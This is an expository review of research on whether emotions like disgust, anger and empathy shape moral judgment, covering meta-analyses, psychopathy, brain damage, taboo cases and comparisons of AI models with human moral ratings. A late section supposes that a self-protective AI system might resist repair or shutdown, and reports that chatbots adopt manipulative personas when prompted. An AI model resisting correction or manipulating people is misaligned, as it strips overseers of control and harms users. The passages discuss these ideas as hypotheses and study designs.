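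Some of the remaining effect may not be due to disgust. A person at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it, and someone watching the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict. Either reaction could carry over to the next judgment, so Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper limit on the effect of disgust. Physical discomfort may also make judgments more severe. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offenses with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. Those with a hand in ice water judged the offenses most severely.

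For moralization, Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of 0.21 in 13 studies of conduct that broke no moral rule. This is larger than the effect they found for amplification, which is surprising if moralization is the stronger claim. They call the evidence preliminary because there were so few studies and the effect was clear only in the published ones.

Salvo and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion about amplification. They combined 101 studies with 18,180 participants and found an average effect of g = 0.40. But the two meta-analyses did not measure the same thing:

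| | Landy and Goodwin | Salvo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of amplification | 50, of which 19 unpublished | 101, all published |
| Design | Experiments only | 49 studies were correlational |
| Disgust | Induced by the experimenter | Induced disgust, and a general tendency to feel disgust |
| Outcomes | Moral judgments and punishment | Also political orientation, religiosity, attitudes to groups, helping and guilt |
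| Average effect | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| After correction for publication bias | −0.01 | No correction |

Including correlational studies matters most because they can't show that disgust causes harsh judgment. A typical one tests whether people who are easily disgusted also judge harshly. If they do, disgust may be the cause, but strict people could also notice filth more, or a conservative outlook could go with both. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* (2017) found that easily disgusted people also give more extreme judgments of competence and beauty, so the link isn't specific to morality.

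Salvo and colleagues also report an average effect of 0.54 for the general tendency to feel disgust and 0.30 for disgust felt at a particular moment. Only the second figure is comparable with Landy and Goodwin's, and it isn't purely experimental. It is based on 61 studies, but only 52 of the 101 studies were not correlational, so at least nine of the 61 were correlational.

The closest comparison is therefore between Salvo and colleagues' 0.30 and the 0.17 that Landy and Goodwin found in published experiments. The wider range of outcomes and the newer studies may explain the rest of the difference. Salvo and colleagues tested for publication bias and found no clear sign of it, so they did not correct their estimate. But they had no unpublished studies to compare with the published ones, which they list as a limitation. Their results also varied greatly by method. Disgusting sights, sounds,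 tastes and smells had an average effect of 0.41, compared with 0.05 for dirty surroundings and 0.00 for cleansing tasks.

Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better guide to whether making people disgusted makes their moral judgments harsher, because all their evidence comes from experiments and much of it is unpublished. Any general effect is probably small and may be zero, although strong tastes and smells could be an exception. Researchers have not settled the question, and *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), an introduction to the debate, still treats the findings as conflicting and sets out several ways to reconcile them.

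### Anger, sympathy and guilt

Anger can also carry over from one case to another. In an experiment that Avramova and Inbar describe, people watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager and then recommended punishments for unrelated offenders who had harmed someone through carelessness. Angrier people recommended harsher punishments if they had learned that the attacker went unpunished, but anger made no difference among those who had learned that he was caught and punished.

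This looks like amplification, but the role of anger is hard to interpret. Someone who hears that a violent man escaped justice may conclude that the courts are too lenient, and that belief could lead to harsher recommendations as well as to anger. An irritating noise avoids this problem because it conveys no information about justice. In one experiment, such a noise made people more severe about harm and unfairness but not about purity violations, which are breaches of norms about sex, food and the body. The sound of vomiting made them more severe about purity violations but not about harm or unfairness. That would suggest that each emotion affects its own kind of case, but when Landy and Goodwin combined all the studies, the effect of disgust was about the same for purity violations as for other offenses.

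Evidence on sympathy is thinner. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski found that increasing people's empathy made them more inclined to reject harming one person to save others. Guilt is the hardest of these emotions to study this way, because people feel it about their own conduct. Experimenters can ask participants to imagine or write about something they did wrong, but this may arouse other emotions too, and it also brings moral thoughts to mind.

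A 2019 review of research on disgust, anger, sympathy and guilt concluded that emotions and moral judgments often occur together, but found little evidence that emotions directly cause the judgments or form part of them. People reliably felt an emotion only when the conduct affected their own welfare or that of someone they valued. The review recommended that psychologists abandon sentimentalism and instead study how people think about harm and welfare.

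The finding is a problem for Prinz, but less of a problem for Smith or Nichols, who accept that people can apply a rule without feeling anything. A link between emotion and welfare also doesn't show that emotion has no effect on moral judgment. Noticing that a friend has suffered could make someone angry, and the anger could make their verdict harsher.

### Testing Greene's theory with load and time pressure

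Researchers can test one prediction of Greene's theory without inducing any emotion. If approval of pushing the man off the footbridge depends on slow, controlled thought, people who are distracted or rushed should approve of it less often. Experimenters have asked people to memorize a pattern of dots while they judge, given them only a few seconds to answer, or tired them out beforehand. Others have encouraged careful thought, which should increase approval.

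A 2024 meta-analysis combined 68 such studies with 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction Greene predicts, but it was tiny (g = 0.06) and not statistically significant. After a trim-and-fill correction it was −0.02. The average was also only 0.03 in studies that used only dilemmas like the footbridge, which Greene could argue are the only fair test. He could also argue that the methods often failed to change how people thought. In studies that checked and found that the method had worked, the effect was 0.11, just large enough to be significant. A small effect therefore remains possible, but these experiments no longer give the theory much support.

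They test only part of Greene's claim, however, which is that disapproval of the push is fast and automatic and that it comes from emotion. An emotional reaction could build slowly, and a person could apply an unemotional rule instantly, so evidence about speed doesn't settle whether the disapproval comes from emotion.

Studies of mood address that question more directly, with mixed results. According to Avramova and Inbar, people who had just watched an amusing video were more willing to approve of the push, which fits the idea that a good mood offsets horror at the push. But people who felt *elevation*, the uplifting emotion of seeing someone act with great goodness, were less willing to approve, even though elevation is also pleasant. The content of an emotion may therefore matter more than whether it feels good or bad.

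### Incidental and integral emotion

Suppose a juror feels sick from a bad egg salad sandwich she ate before court. Her nausea is an *incidental emotion* because its source has nothing to do with the act she is judging. If hearing what the defendant did then makes her feel sick, that is an *integral emotion* because the act itself causes it. *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (Strohminger, 2017), which gives this example, argues that psychologists have treated the two as interchangeable without good evidence that they are.

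Nearly all the experiments on disgust induced the incidental kind, but sentimentalists are mainly interested in the integral kind. Incidental disgust can affect a verdict only if the person mistakes at least some of it for a reaction to the act. Ines, the imaginary judge who multiplies disgust by 1.5, gave eating the family dog 7 points, 2 more than she needs to condemn it. If a foul smell adds 2 points of disgust and she attributes a tenth of this to the story, her total rises by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, to 7.3, and her verdict stays the same. But if something stopped her from feeling disgust at the meal itself, her total would drop to 1 and she would call it fine. An experiment with smells would therefore show almost no effect on her judgment, even though her verdict depends on disgust.

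An emotion's effect on moral judgment may also depend on when it arises. A person in a smelly room is disgusted before she starts the story, whereas integral disgust arises only once she has read what happened. Strohminger points out that emotions direct attention, and that the order in which people learn the facts can change their moral judgments.

Her argument also limits what the successful experiments could have shown. Sadness may make people do worse on a math exam, but that would not show that mathematics normally requires emotion. Likewise, if a bad smell did make people judge more harshly, that would not show that disgust normally plays a part in their judgments. The weak results therefore remove an argument for sentimentalism but give little reason to reject it.

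A model trained on human verdicts gets no information about an annotator's incidental disgust, which is disgust caused by something other than the story being judged. If the effect of this disgust is as small as Landy and Goodwin estimate, developers lose little by ignoring it. Integral emotion, which the story itself causes, matters more to developers because it varies with the story.

### How to test integral emotion

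Adding disgusting details to a story can change integral emotion, as Nichols did in a study of table manners. People thought it worse for a dinner guest to spit in his glass than to commit an ordinary breach of etiquette, and they thought spitting would be wrong whatever the host's rules were. But the details change the facts as well as the feeling. When Edward Royzman and his colleagues repeated the study, participants said that the disgusting acts affected other people badly, for instance by repulsing them, so their verdicts could have come from a judgment about harm.

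A better design would keep the story the same and weaken the reaction to it. Half the participants could take a remedy for nausea and the other half a placebo, without knowing which they had. Everyone would then read about the family that ate its dog and, for comparison, about a theft that isn't disgusting. They would rate how disgusted they felt, how much harm they saw and how wrong each act was. If the remedy made people less disgusted by the dog story and less likely to condemn it, but didn't change their harm ratings or their judgment of the theft, integral disgust would be the most likely explanation. If people felt less disgust but judged eating the dog just as wrong, disgust probably wasn't contributing to their judgment.

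To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, such an experiment would need about 350 people split between two groups. For an effect of 0.11, Landy and Goodwin calculate that it would need 2,598.

Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and Gordon Heltzel used a similar design in 2019, with ginger as the remedy. In some of their experiments, people who had taken ginger judged purity violations less harshly than people who had taken a placebo. The effect appeared for moderately severe violations but not for extreme ones, so integral disgust may matter most when people have less reason to be sure of their verdict.

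## People with weakened or heightened emotions, and the comparison of AI with psychopaths

Personality or brain damage can weaken or strengthen an emotion for years, whereas a nausea remedy weakens one for an hour or two. If moral judgment depends on the emotion, people with these lasting differences should judge differently from other people. Unlike a foul smell, these differences can change how people react to the act they are judging. But people are not assigned to them at random, so something other than emotion may explain any difference in judgment.

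Psychopathy, the best-studied case, is a cluster of personality traits that includes a lack of empathy and guilt, superficial charm, dishonesty and poor impulse control. Clinicians usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist and typically diagnose it at a score of 30 or more out of 40. Many researchers instead give questionnaires to students or the general public and treat psychopathy as a matter of degree.

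### Whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions

The psychologist Robert Blair tested psychopaths with a task first used on children. Respondents consider a pupil who hits another and a pupil who talks in class. They say how wrong each act is and why, and whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three usually say that the teacher's permission would make talking acceptable but not hitting. Nichols attributes this distinction to the distress people feel at others' suffering. If he is right, people who feel little of that distress should have trouble making the distinction.

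Blair expected psychopaths to think hitting would be acceptable if the rules allowed it. But according to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), the ten imprisoned psychopaths in his 1995 study tended to say that none of the acts they were asked about would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. A lack of empathy might explain why someone would excuse hitting, but it doesn't obviously explain why he would condemn talking in class. Sackris suggests in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment* that the men wanted to seem especially moral because they were locked up. He adds that only six of the ten failed to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention as other people do.

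Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task, which made it harder to look good by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. According to Sackris, every attempt to replicate Blair's result has failed, and a 2020 review of 25 years of research concluded that psychopaths can make moral judgments as well as other people do.

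### A small link between psychopathy and moral judgment

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) is a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used sacrificial dilemmas such as the footbridge case, and the meta-analysis counted approval of the sacrifice as atypical. Others asked people to rank reasons for and against an act, such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife, and scored them on how far they put general principles above self-interest.

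The average correlation between psychopathy and atypical judgment was r = .14, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 54% of people with above-average psychopathy would also be above average in atypical judgment, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for the ranking of reasons, though the .10 could be due to chance. Published studies averaged .18 and unpublished ones .03, so even the small overall figure may be too high. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −.41 to .67.

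Psychopathy had a clearer link to what people say they care about. In a common questionnaire, people rate how relevant they find each of the *moral foundations*, Haidt and Graham's classes of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). In six studies with 4,294 participants, people higher in psychopathy gave less weight to care (r = −.26), fairness (−.17), purity (−.15) and authority (−.14).

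Marshall and colleagues say psychopaths may understand morality but care little about it, or may just have learned which answers other people accept. They quote an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". Prinz goes further and concludes that psychopaths have no moral concepts, or very different ones from ours.

The usual tests may miss a deficit, though. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without any emotional response. When they asked separately about causing fear and causing physical harm, psychopathy did affect judgments about causing fear, possibly because everyone is taught not to injure people, while rules about frightening them are vaguer and people have to rely more on their own reactions.

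### Caring more about lives or less about rules

Sacrificial dilemmas have another weakness. Someone who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge may care a great deal about the five people on the track, or may care little about killing. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, separate the two with a method called the CNI model, which uses four versions of each dilemma. In their example, a hospital director is treating a student with a contagious virus:

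| Version | The moral norm favors | The consequences favor |
|---|---|---|
| A drug would stop the spread but kill the student. The virus is deadly to children and the elderly. | Not acting | Acting |
| The same drug is available, but the virus only causes stomach cramps. | Not acting | Not acting |
| Sending the student home would save her but might spread the virus, which only causes cramps. | Acting | Acting |
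| Sending her home would save her but might spread the virus, which is deadly to others. | Acting | Not acting |

The model estimates three numbers between 0 and 1. C is the probability that the consequences determine the answer. If they don't, N is the probability that the norm does. If neither does, I is the probability that the person prefers to do nothing. The probability of giving the fatal drug when it would save more lives is therefore

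P = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that C is 0.2, N is 0.6 and I is 0.5. Then P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.36. If N falls to 0.3 and nothing else changes, P rises to 0.48. This person now looks more concerned with saving lives, but C hasn't changed. In the second version of the dilemma, the drug would only prevent cramps, so C no longer adds to the probability of giving it. The same fall in N still raises that probability, from 0.16 to 0.28.

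Luke and colleagues applied this model to 443 people in *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*. More psychopathic people were less sensitive to moral norms, a difference linked specifically to the interpersonal and emotional sides of psychopathy. Their sensitivity to consequences was not reliably different. So their moral judgment is partly changed, and a count of "utilitarian" answers would be a misleading measure of how.

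### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps produce emotional responses. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to both sides of this region that occurred in adulthood. These patients had very little empathy, guilt or embarrassment, but their intelligence was generally intact and they still knew moral norms. The study compared them with 12 people who had other brain damage and 12 healthy people.

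Everyone read 50 scenarios. The patients answered like the others when a scenario had no moral content or involved only indirect harm, as in the switch case. They also answered normally in eight scenarios about direct harm where the choice was easy, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and all six patients rejected every act.

The patients differed from healthy people in 13 harder scenarios, such as smothering one's baby to save a group of people. They were more willing to act in all 13, with an odds ratio of 4.7. If 20% of healthy people said yes to a scenario, that ratio would correspond to about 54% of patients saying yes. An independent group had rated the easy and hard scenarios as about equally emotional. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules against harming people and in favor of saving as many as possible. In their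 account, these rules were enough to decide the easy scenarios but conflicted in the hard ones, where the patients had no strong reaction against the harm to outweigh the number of lives saved.

Six patients is a small sample, but other studies have found similar results. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine more studies of people with frontal brain damage or a related dementia. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the reverse in people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory. These patients showed more emotional arousal than usual and were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

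However, brain damage affects more than emotion. According to the review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, people with ventromedial damage also give too little weight to intentions, so they misjudge failed attempts and accidents. Not all their emotions are weaker, either. They often lose their temper when somebody frustrates them, and in one experiment they rejected unfair offers of money unusually often.

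The wording of the questions matters too. Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you … in order to …?", which in Malle's terms calls for a moral decision rather than a moral judgment. Marshall and colleagues include a study of 102 French students in which psychopathic traits affected moral choices but not moral judgments. The patients might likewise have said that smothering the baby was wrong but that they would do it anyway.

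These patients are most relevant to an AI system that has to work out verdicts from explicit rules. Such a system could match people's judgments in easy cases but fail when rules conflict. A system trained on human verdicts has an advantage because it can learn from hard cases how people with ordinary emotions resolve those conflicts.

### People who are easily disgusted

*Disgust sensitivity* is how readily and strongly a person feels disgust. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) combined 512 correlations between disgust sensitivity and moral judgment, from samples totaling 72,443 people. The average correlation was r = .23, and the link was stronger for sexual disgust. Assuming bell curves as before, about 57% of people with above-average disgust sensitivity would also be harsher than average in their moral judgments. Knowing someone's disgust sensitivity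 would therefore slightly improve a prediction of how harshly they judge.

As mentioned earlier, the link extends beyond morality to judgments of competence and beauty. It also extends beyond disgust. Landy and Piazza, in *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust*, asked 202 people how strongly they would feel various emotions at things like mold on leftovers. The same people rated the wrongness of moral violations, broken school rules and acts that were merely unwise, such as eating junk food. The table shows how some of the emotions correlated with these ratings:

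| Tendency to feel | Moral violations | Broken school rules | Unwise acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgusted | .30 | .32 | .31 |
| Irritated | .18 | .26 | .36 |
| Angry | .05 | .31 | .41 |
| Afraid | −.07 | .28 | .32 |

Disgust had the strongest link to judgments of moral violations, but anger had the strongest link to judgments of unwise acts. Landy and Piazza conclude that people with strong feelings tend to make more extreme judgments of many kinds. Like the experiments that induce disgust, these correlations give little reason to think that disgust has a special role in moral judgment generally. A model that predicts individual people's verdicts might do nearly as well by estimating how strongly each person reacts overall as by estimating their sensitivity to disgust, except perhaps in cases about sex or the body.

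### The argument that AI resembles a psychopath

Journalists often call AI systems psychopaths. Nerantzi (2025), in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, examines what the comparison could mean and describes both as "amoral yet rational". Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. Moral emotions such as guilt and compassion are crucial for judging morally and for being moved to act on the judgment.
2. Psychopaths lack these emotions because of a disorder, and AI systems lack them because they are not sentient.
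3. Both can still find effective ways of reaching their goals.
4. Agents like this are prone to harm others when the harm serves their goals.

She limits the comparison to AI agents built to achieve assigned goals as well as possible, and to people who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive or violent. She mainly asks whether such agents can be morally or criminally responsible.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognizing people's emotions and displaying sympathy, and that this leaves out feeling and promotes sociopathic behavior. As a remedy, they call for AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes a design by two of the group, Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man. The system would track internal variables that stand for its own "health" and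 try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it.

The human evidence supports only part of this case. Psychopaths mostly make ordinary moral judgments, so we can't infer from them that a system without moral emotions must judge badly. Nerantzi relies on Blair's work to claim that psychopaths treat all wrongs as breaches of convention, but the psychopaths in Blair's 1995 study treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and later studies did not replicate their difficulty in distinguishing the two.

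The link between psychopathy and bad conduct is stronger, but part of it comes from how psychopathy is measured. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017) point out in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* that Hare's checklist counts juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record toward the score. Impulsiveness may also explain some of the harm that psychopaths do. Many of them seem to know what is wrong and do it anyway, so the comparison with AI is more relevant to whether a system acts well than to whether it can predict people's moral judgments.

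Psychopaths still have some emotional responses. In a 1997 study by Blair and his colleagues, psychopathic men had a weaker skin response than other men to pictures of crying faces, but a normal one to pictures of a snake or a shark. A more general loss of emotion has different effects. After surgery for a brain tumor, Damasio's patient Elliot became emotionally flat. He struggled to choose a date for a doctor's appointment and took irrational risks, rather than becoming ruthlessly efficient. A psychopath is dangerous because he still wants things for himself and other people's suffering doesn't restrain him. An AI agent gets its goals from training and instructions, so the danger depends on how much weight people's interests have in those goals.

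Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated predicting others from caring about them. Their simulated agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much an agent values its partner's points:

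value = (1 − λ) × own points + λ × partner's points

Suppose an agent correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate. If it has no concern for its partner (λ = 0), defecting is worth 5 and cooperating 3, so it defects. With the same prediction but λ = 0.5, defecting is worth 2.5 and cooperating 3, so it cooperates. In the simulations, agents with λ = 0 did not cooperate even when given a better model of their partner, but agents did cooperate when both had strong concern for each other. When concern was one-sided, the less caring agent could exploit the other.

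The game is far simpler than the situations that real AI agents face, and the researchers set λ by hand. But the agents did not share each other's feelings or have any "health" to protect, which suggests that an agent can give weight to others' interests without being vulnerable itself. Vulnerability also doesn't guarantee concern for others, since human psychopaths have bodies that can be hurt. Nerantzi cites evidence that psychopaths tolerate pain unusually well and that this goes with indifference to others' pain, so people's sensitivity to their own pain may be connected to their concern for others. In a machine, designers would have to build that connection. Damasio accepts this when he says that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. Without the connection, a system that guards its own health might resist being repaired or switched off.

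### Whether training on human text supplies what psychopaths lack

Jack Abbott, a diagnosed psychopath who wrote a book about his life in prison, said he knew many emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A language model also learns about emotions through words, so comparing AI with psychopaths seems apt.

Psychopaths mainly lack the usual behavioral response to another person's distress. Many know what others feel well enough to manipulate them. Training on human text could give a model something like the usual response, because most writers are not psychopaths. In stories and letters, people who see someone crying often stop what they are doing and help. A model that learns to continue such text learns to connect distress with helping, and developers can strengthen the connection by rewarding considerate answers. The model could then behave as a compassionate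 person would, whether or not it felt anything.

Nerantzi would call this a simulation of empathy. That may determine whether the model can be blamed, but whether it will do harm depends on how reliably the connection works. A model might comfort an upset user and then ignore the people it harms while carrying out a task. Studies of models' internals can help show whether representations of emotion influence both kinds of behavior.

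The connection may also be easy to override. The psychologist Roshni Lulla told Crable that chatbots readily adopt psychopathic, manipulative or narcissistic characters when prompted, and often go further than instructed. Strongly prosocial prompts made them only "kind of neutral". A person's psychopathic traits are fairly stable, but a model may be callous in one conversation and considerate in the next, so a single test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

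A better test would compare what a model says with what it does. Researchers could give an AI agent two tasks that differ only in whether the fastest method hurts a bystander. The instructions would not mention the harm. Separately, they could ask the model whether using the harmful method would be wrong. A model that resembled a psychopath in the relevant way would condemn the method when asked but use it equally often in both tasks.

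## Cases that disgust or anger without harm, judged by people and by models

Most acts that people call wrong hurt somebody, so a model that learned only about harm would still match many human verdicts. Cases that disgust or anger people without hurting anyone are a better test of whether emotion explains anything that harm doesn't. Psychologists began giving people such cases decades ago, and researchers have since given some of the same ones to AI models.

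### Harmless taboo cases

The story of the family that ate its dog is a harmless taboo case, a story about conduct that disgusts or offends many people although nobody in it gets hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias used this story and four others like it in 1993. In the others, a woman cuts up an old flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave, a brother and sister like to kiss each other on the mouth in private, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

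The researchers presented the stories to 360 adults and children of high and low social class in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. Students at elite universities mostly saw the acts as breaches of custom or matters of personal taste. Most other respondents, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs. They said, for example, that somebody should stop or punish the person, or that the act would be bad even in a country where everyone did it. Well-educated people in the three cities judged the acts more like one another than like their poorer neighbors.

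Among the people who moralized the acts, how much an act bothered them predicted their verdict better than how much harm they saw in it. This correlation fits the idea that the feeling produces the verdict, but an act might also bother people because they already think it wrong.

Whatever caused the differences between groups, training a model on all these verdicts without identifying who gave them would create the same problem as with Ines and Tom, the imaginary judges who disagreed about the dog.

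### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt also asked people about two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once while on vacation. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. Most people condemned the siblings at once and then looked for a reason. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the siblings had used contraception and suffered no emotional damage. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that people had reached their verdict by intuition and reasoned only to defend it.

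Edward Royzman and two colleagues replied in 2015 that most people do not believe the story. Their participants tended to doubt the text's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. Someone with this doubt has a good reason to condemn the act, even if the interviewer refuses to accept it. Once the researchers excluded people who had such doubts or some other reason for their verdict, very few truly dumbfounded people were left.

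This reply works less well for the dog story, because about two-thirds of the adults in the 1993 study named nobody the meal might harm. They may still have had vaguer worries that a single question did not bring out. Disgust could also cause such worries, because people who recoil from an act may find it hard to believe it will end well. In that case, Haidt and Royzman would both be partly right.

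A model that reads about Julie and Mark also has to accept or discount the story's assurances that nobody gets hurt. If it accepts them and condemns only harm, it won't condemn the siblings and will disagree with most people. It could match people by learning that readers distrust such assurances, which is a fact about their beliefs, or by learning that incest disgusts them. Both would lead to the same verdict, so agreement with people on a harmless taboo case is weak evidence that a model represents disgust.

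### Whether each kind of violation has its own emotion

The anthropologist Richard Shweder distinguished three moral codes: an ethics of *autonomy*, which covers harm, rights and personal freedom; an ethics of *community*, which covers duty and hierarchy; and an ethics of *divinity*, which covers purity. In 1999 Paul Rozin, Haidt and two colleagues proposed that people feel anger at violations of autonomy, contempt at violations of community and disgust at violations of purity. When the researchers described violations to students in the United States and Japan, the students tended to choose the emotion word or face that the proposal predicted.

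If kinds of violation reliably matched particular emotions, developers could infer the emotion from the kind of violation. A model that sorted violations correctly would then have most of the information about emotion it needed, without anyone measuring what people felt.

Constructionist psychologists reject the idea that anger and disgust each respond to one particular kind of wrong. They think both emotions are built from the same basic ingredients, such as a general unpleasant feeling that people interpret in context. Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness*, review several findings that support this criticism. In a comparison across cultures, anger was the main response to violations of both autonomy and community, while violations of sacred things aroused several negative emotions, not disgust in particular. In another study, people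 responded to harm and to impurity with equal anger and seldom expressed disgust at either.

Vives and colleagues then tested their suspicion that attention to a victim brings out anger, while attention to a wrongdoer's character brings out disgust. For four seconds, participants read a sentence such as "A person is tripped by someone on the street" or "A person trips someone on the street". They then saw a face and pressed a key to say whether they would expect its emotion from an onlooker.

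In the first study, with 173 people, the odds that participants expected anger were 2.3 times the odds for disgust when the sentence was about the victim. When it was about the wrongdoer, they expected the two emotions about equally often. In the second study, with 139 people, there was no clear difference between how often participants expected anger and disgust in either condition. In both studies, participants expected sadness and anger at rates within roughly 4 percentage points of each other when the sentence was about the victim.

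These results concern the emotions people think are fitting, which may differ from those they feel. The researchers excluded purity violations because many have no victim, so the experiments could not test whether impurity arouses disgust. But the results suggest that condemnation often comes with sorrow for the victim, which a scheme of three condemning emotions leaves out.

Most comparisons between models and people sort cases by moral foundation and do not measure emotion. A *purity gap*, meaning a model's tendency to judge purity violations less severely than people do, is therefore only indirect evidence about emotion. If the foundations do not correspond to particular emotions, a model with this gap may mishandle disgust, several emotions or none.

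### Delphi and the five taboo cases

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million examples of human judgments about everyday situations. Its developers gave it no general principles. Users typed in a situation, and Delphi classed it as good, bad or discretionary and added a short comment such as "It's ok."

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out which principles Delphi had learned. They rewrote questionnaires designed for people as statements that Delphi could classify. On one questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave the most weight to autonomy, followed by divinity and then community. On another, its answers gave more weight to care and fairness than to authority, purity and loyalty. Delphi classed all five taboo cases as wrong. Fraser and colleagues had expected it to excuse them, because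 people in the 1993 study who based their morality mainly on autonomy and harm had tended to do so.

Another of their tests suggests that Delphi may treat unusual behavior as wrong, rather than having absorbed people's disgust. They entered 16 descriptions of odd but innocent behavior, such as a man putting ketchup all over his chicken Caesar salad. People had rated these acts 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi called 11 of the 16 wrong and classed none as discretionary. With a rule that unusual behavior is wrong, Delphi would condemn both the salad and the dog dinner without any information about disgust.

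The questionnaire results are also unreliable. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of the test, so the researchers had to rank the foundations by how consistently it rejected milder statements of the opposite view. Delphi also rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it follows tradition and the claim that such an action may be wrong. The mismatch between Delphi's principles and its verdicts may therefore partly result from unreliable measurements of both.

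### Newer models compared with people

Newer models can match people closely on average. *Value Entanglement* (2026) compared human and model moral ratings of acts described in a set of sentences, and found correlations of .91 to .98 for three open models. But correlations this high can hide a systematic gap. The correlation would not change if a model rated every act half a point too leniently, and it would fall only slightly if the model was too lenient about a few purity violations among many other acts.

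Comparisons by moral foundation can find such gaps. Most use a set of 116 one-sentence vignettes that Clifford and colleagues published in 2015. Each vignette describes a violation of one foundation, and human raters scored how wrong it was from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The set adds liberty to the original five foundations. One purity vignette, about a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner, is close to one of the 1993 stories.

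Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned the vignettes into *MM-MoralBench*, a test for models that take in both images and text. They generated ten variants of each vignette and made each variant into a picture, with the main character's words in a speech bubble. In three tasks, the models judged whether the behavior was wrong, named the foundation it violated, and chose what the character should say. All four commercial models scored lowest on sanctity, the test's name for purity. The table compares the human ratings of the original vignettes with the average accuracy of GPT-5, which was added in a later version of the test and performed best.

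| Foundation | Average human rating (0 to 4) | People who called the acts wrong | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.80 | 96.5% | 0.908 |
| Care | 2.79 | 93.8% | 0.827 |
| Liberty | 2.57 | 91.6% | 0.781 |
| Authority | 2.34 | 89.9% | 0.724 |
| Sanctity | 2.81 | 88.8% | 0.636 |
| Loyalty | 1.99 | 82.1% | 0.697 |

Yan and colleagues stress that people rated sanctity violations the most wrong while models did worst on them. But people's ratings for sanctity, fairness and care are almost identical, and fewer people called the sanctity violations wrong at all. Ranking the types of violation by GPT-5's accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by the share of people who called them wrong, except that sanctity and loyalty are swapped. GPT-5's score on sanctity may be low partly because people disagree more about these cases.

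The accuracy figure also combines verdicts with labels, because it averages the three tasks. A model that got every sanctity verdict and every choice of words right but always named the wrong foundation would score 0.667, close to GPT-5's 0.636. Models in the test often attributed violations of other foundations to care or fairness, which lowers their score even when the verdict is correct.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) avoided this problem by asking only for ratings of wrongness. He gave the vignettes to 21 models from six companies and compared their ratings with the human averages. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty violations, such as an employee joking with competitors about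 his company's bad year. Most of the models gave odd but innocent behavior a score of about 0, so they did not share Delphi's tendency to condemn unusual behavior.

For nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human averages. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced them, so the trend may have changed. The human baseline is uncertain too. Kirgis calls the sample nationally representative, but Fraser and colleagues say that 330 people aged 18 to 40 rated the odd behaviors in the same set. Older people tend to endorse more of the foundations, so the gap between models and the whole adult population could be larger than he found.

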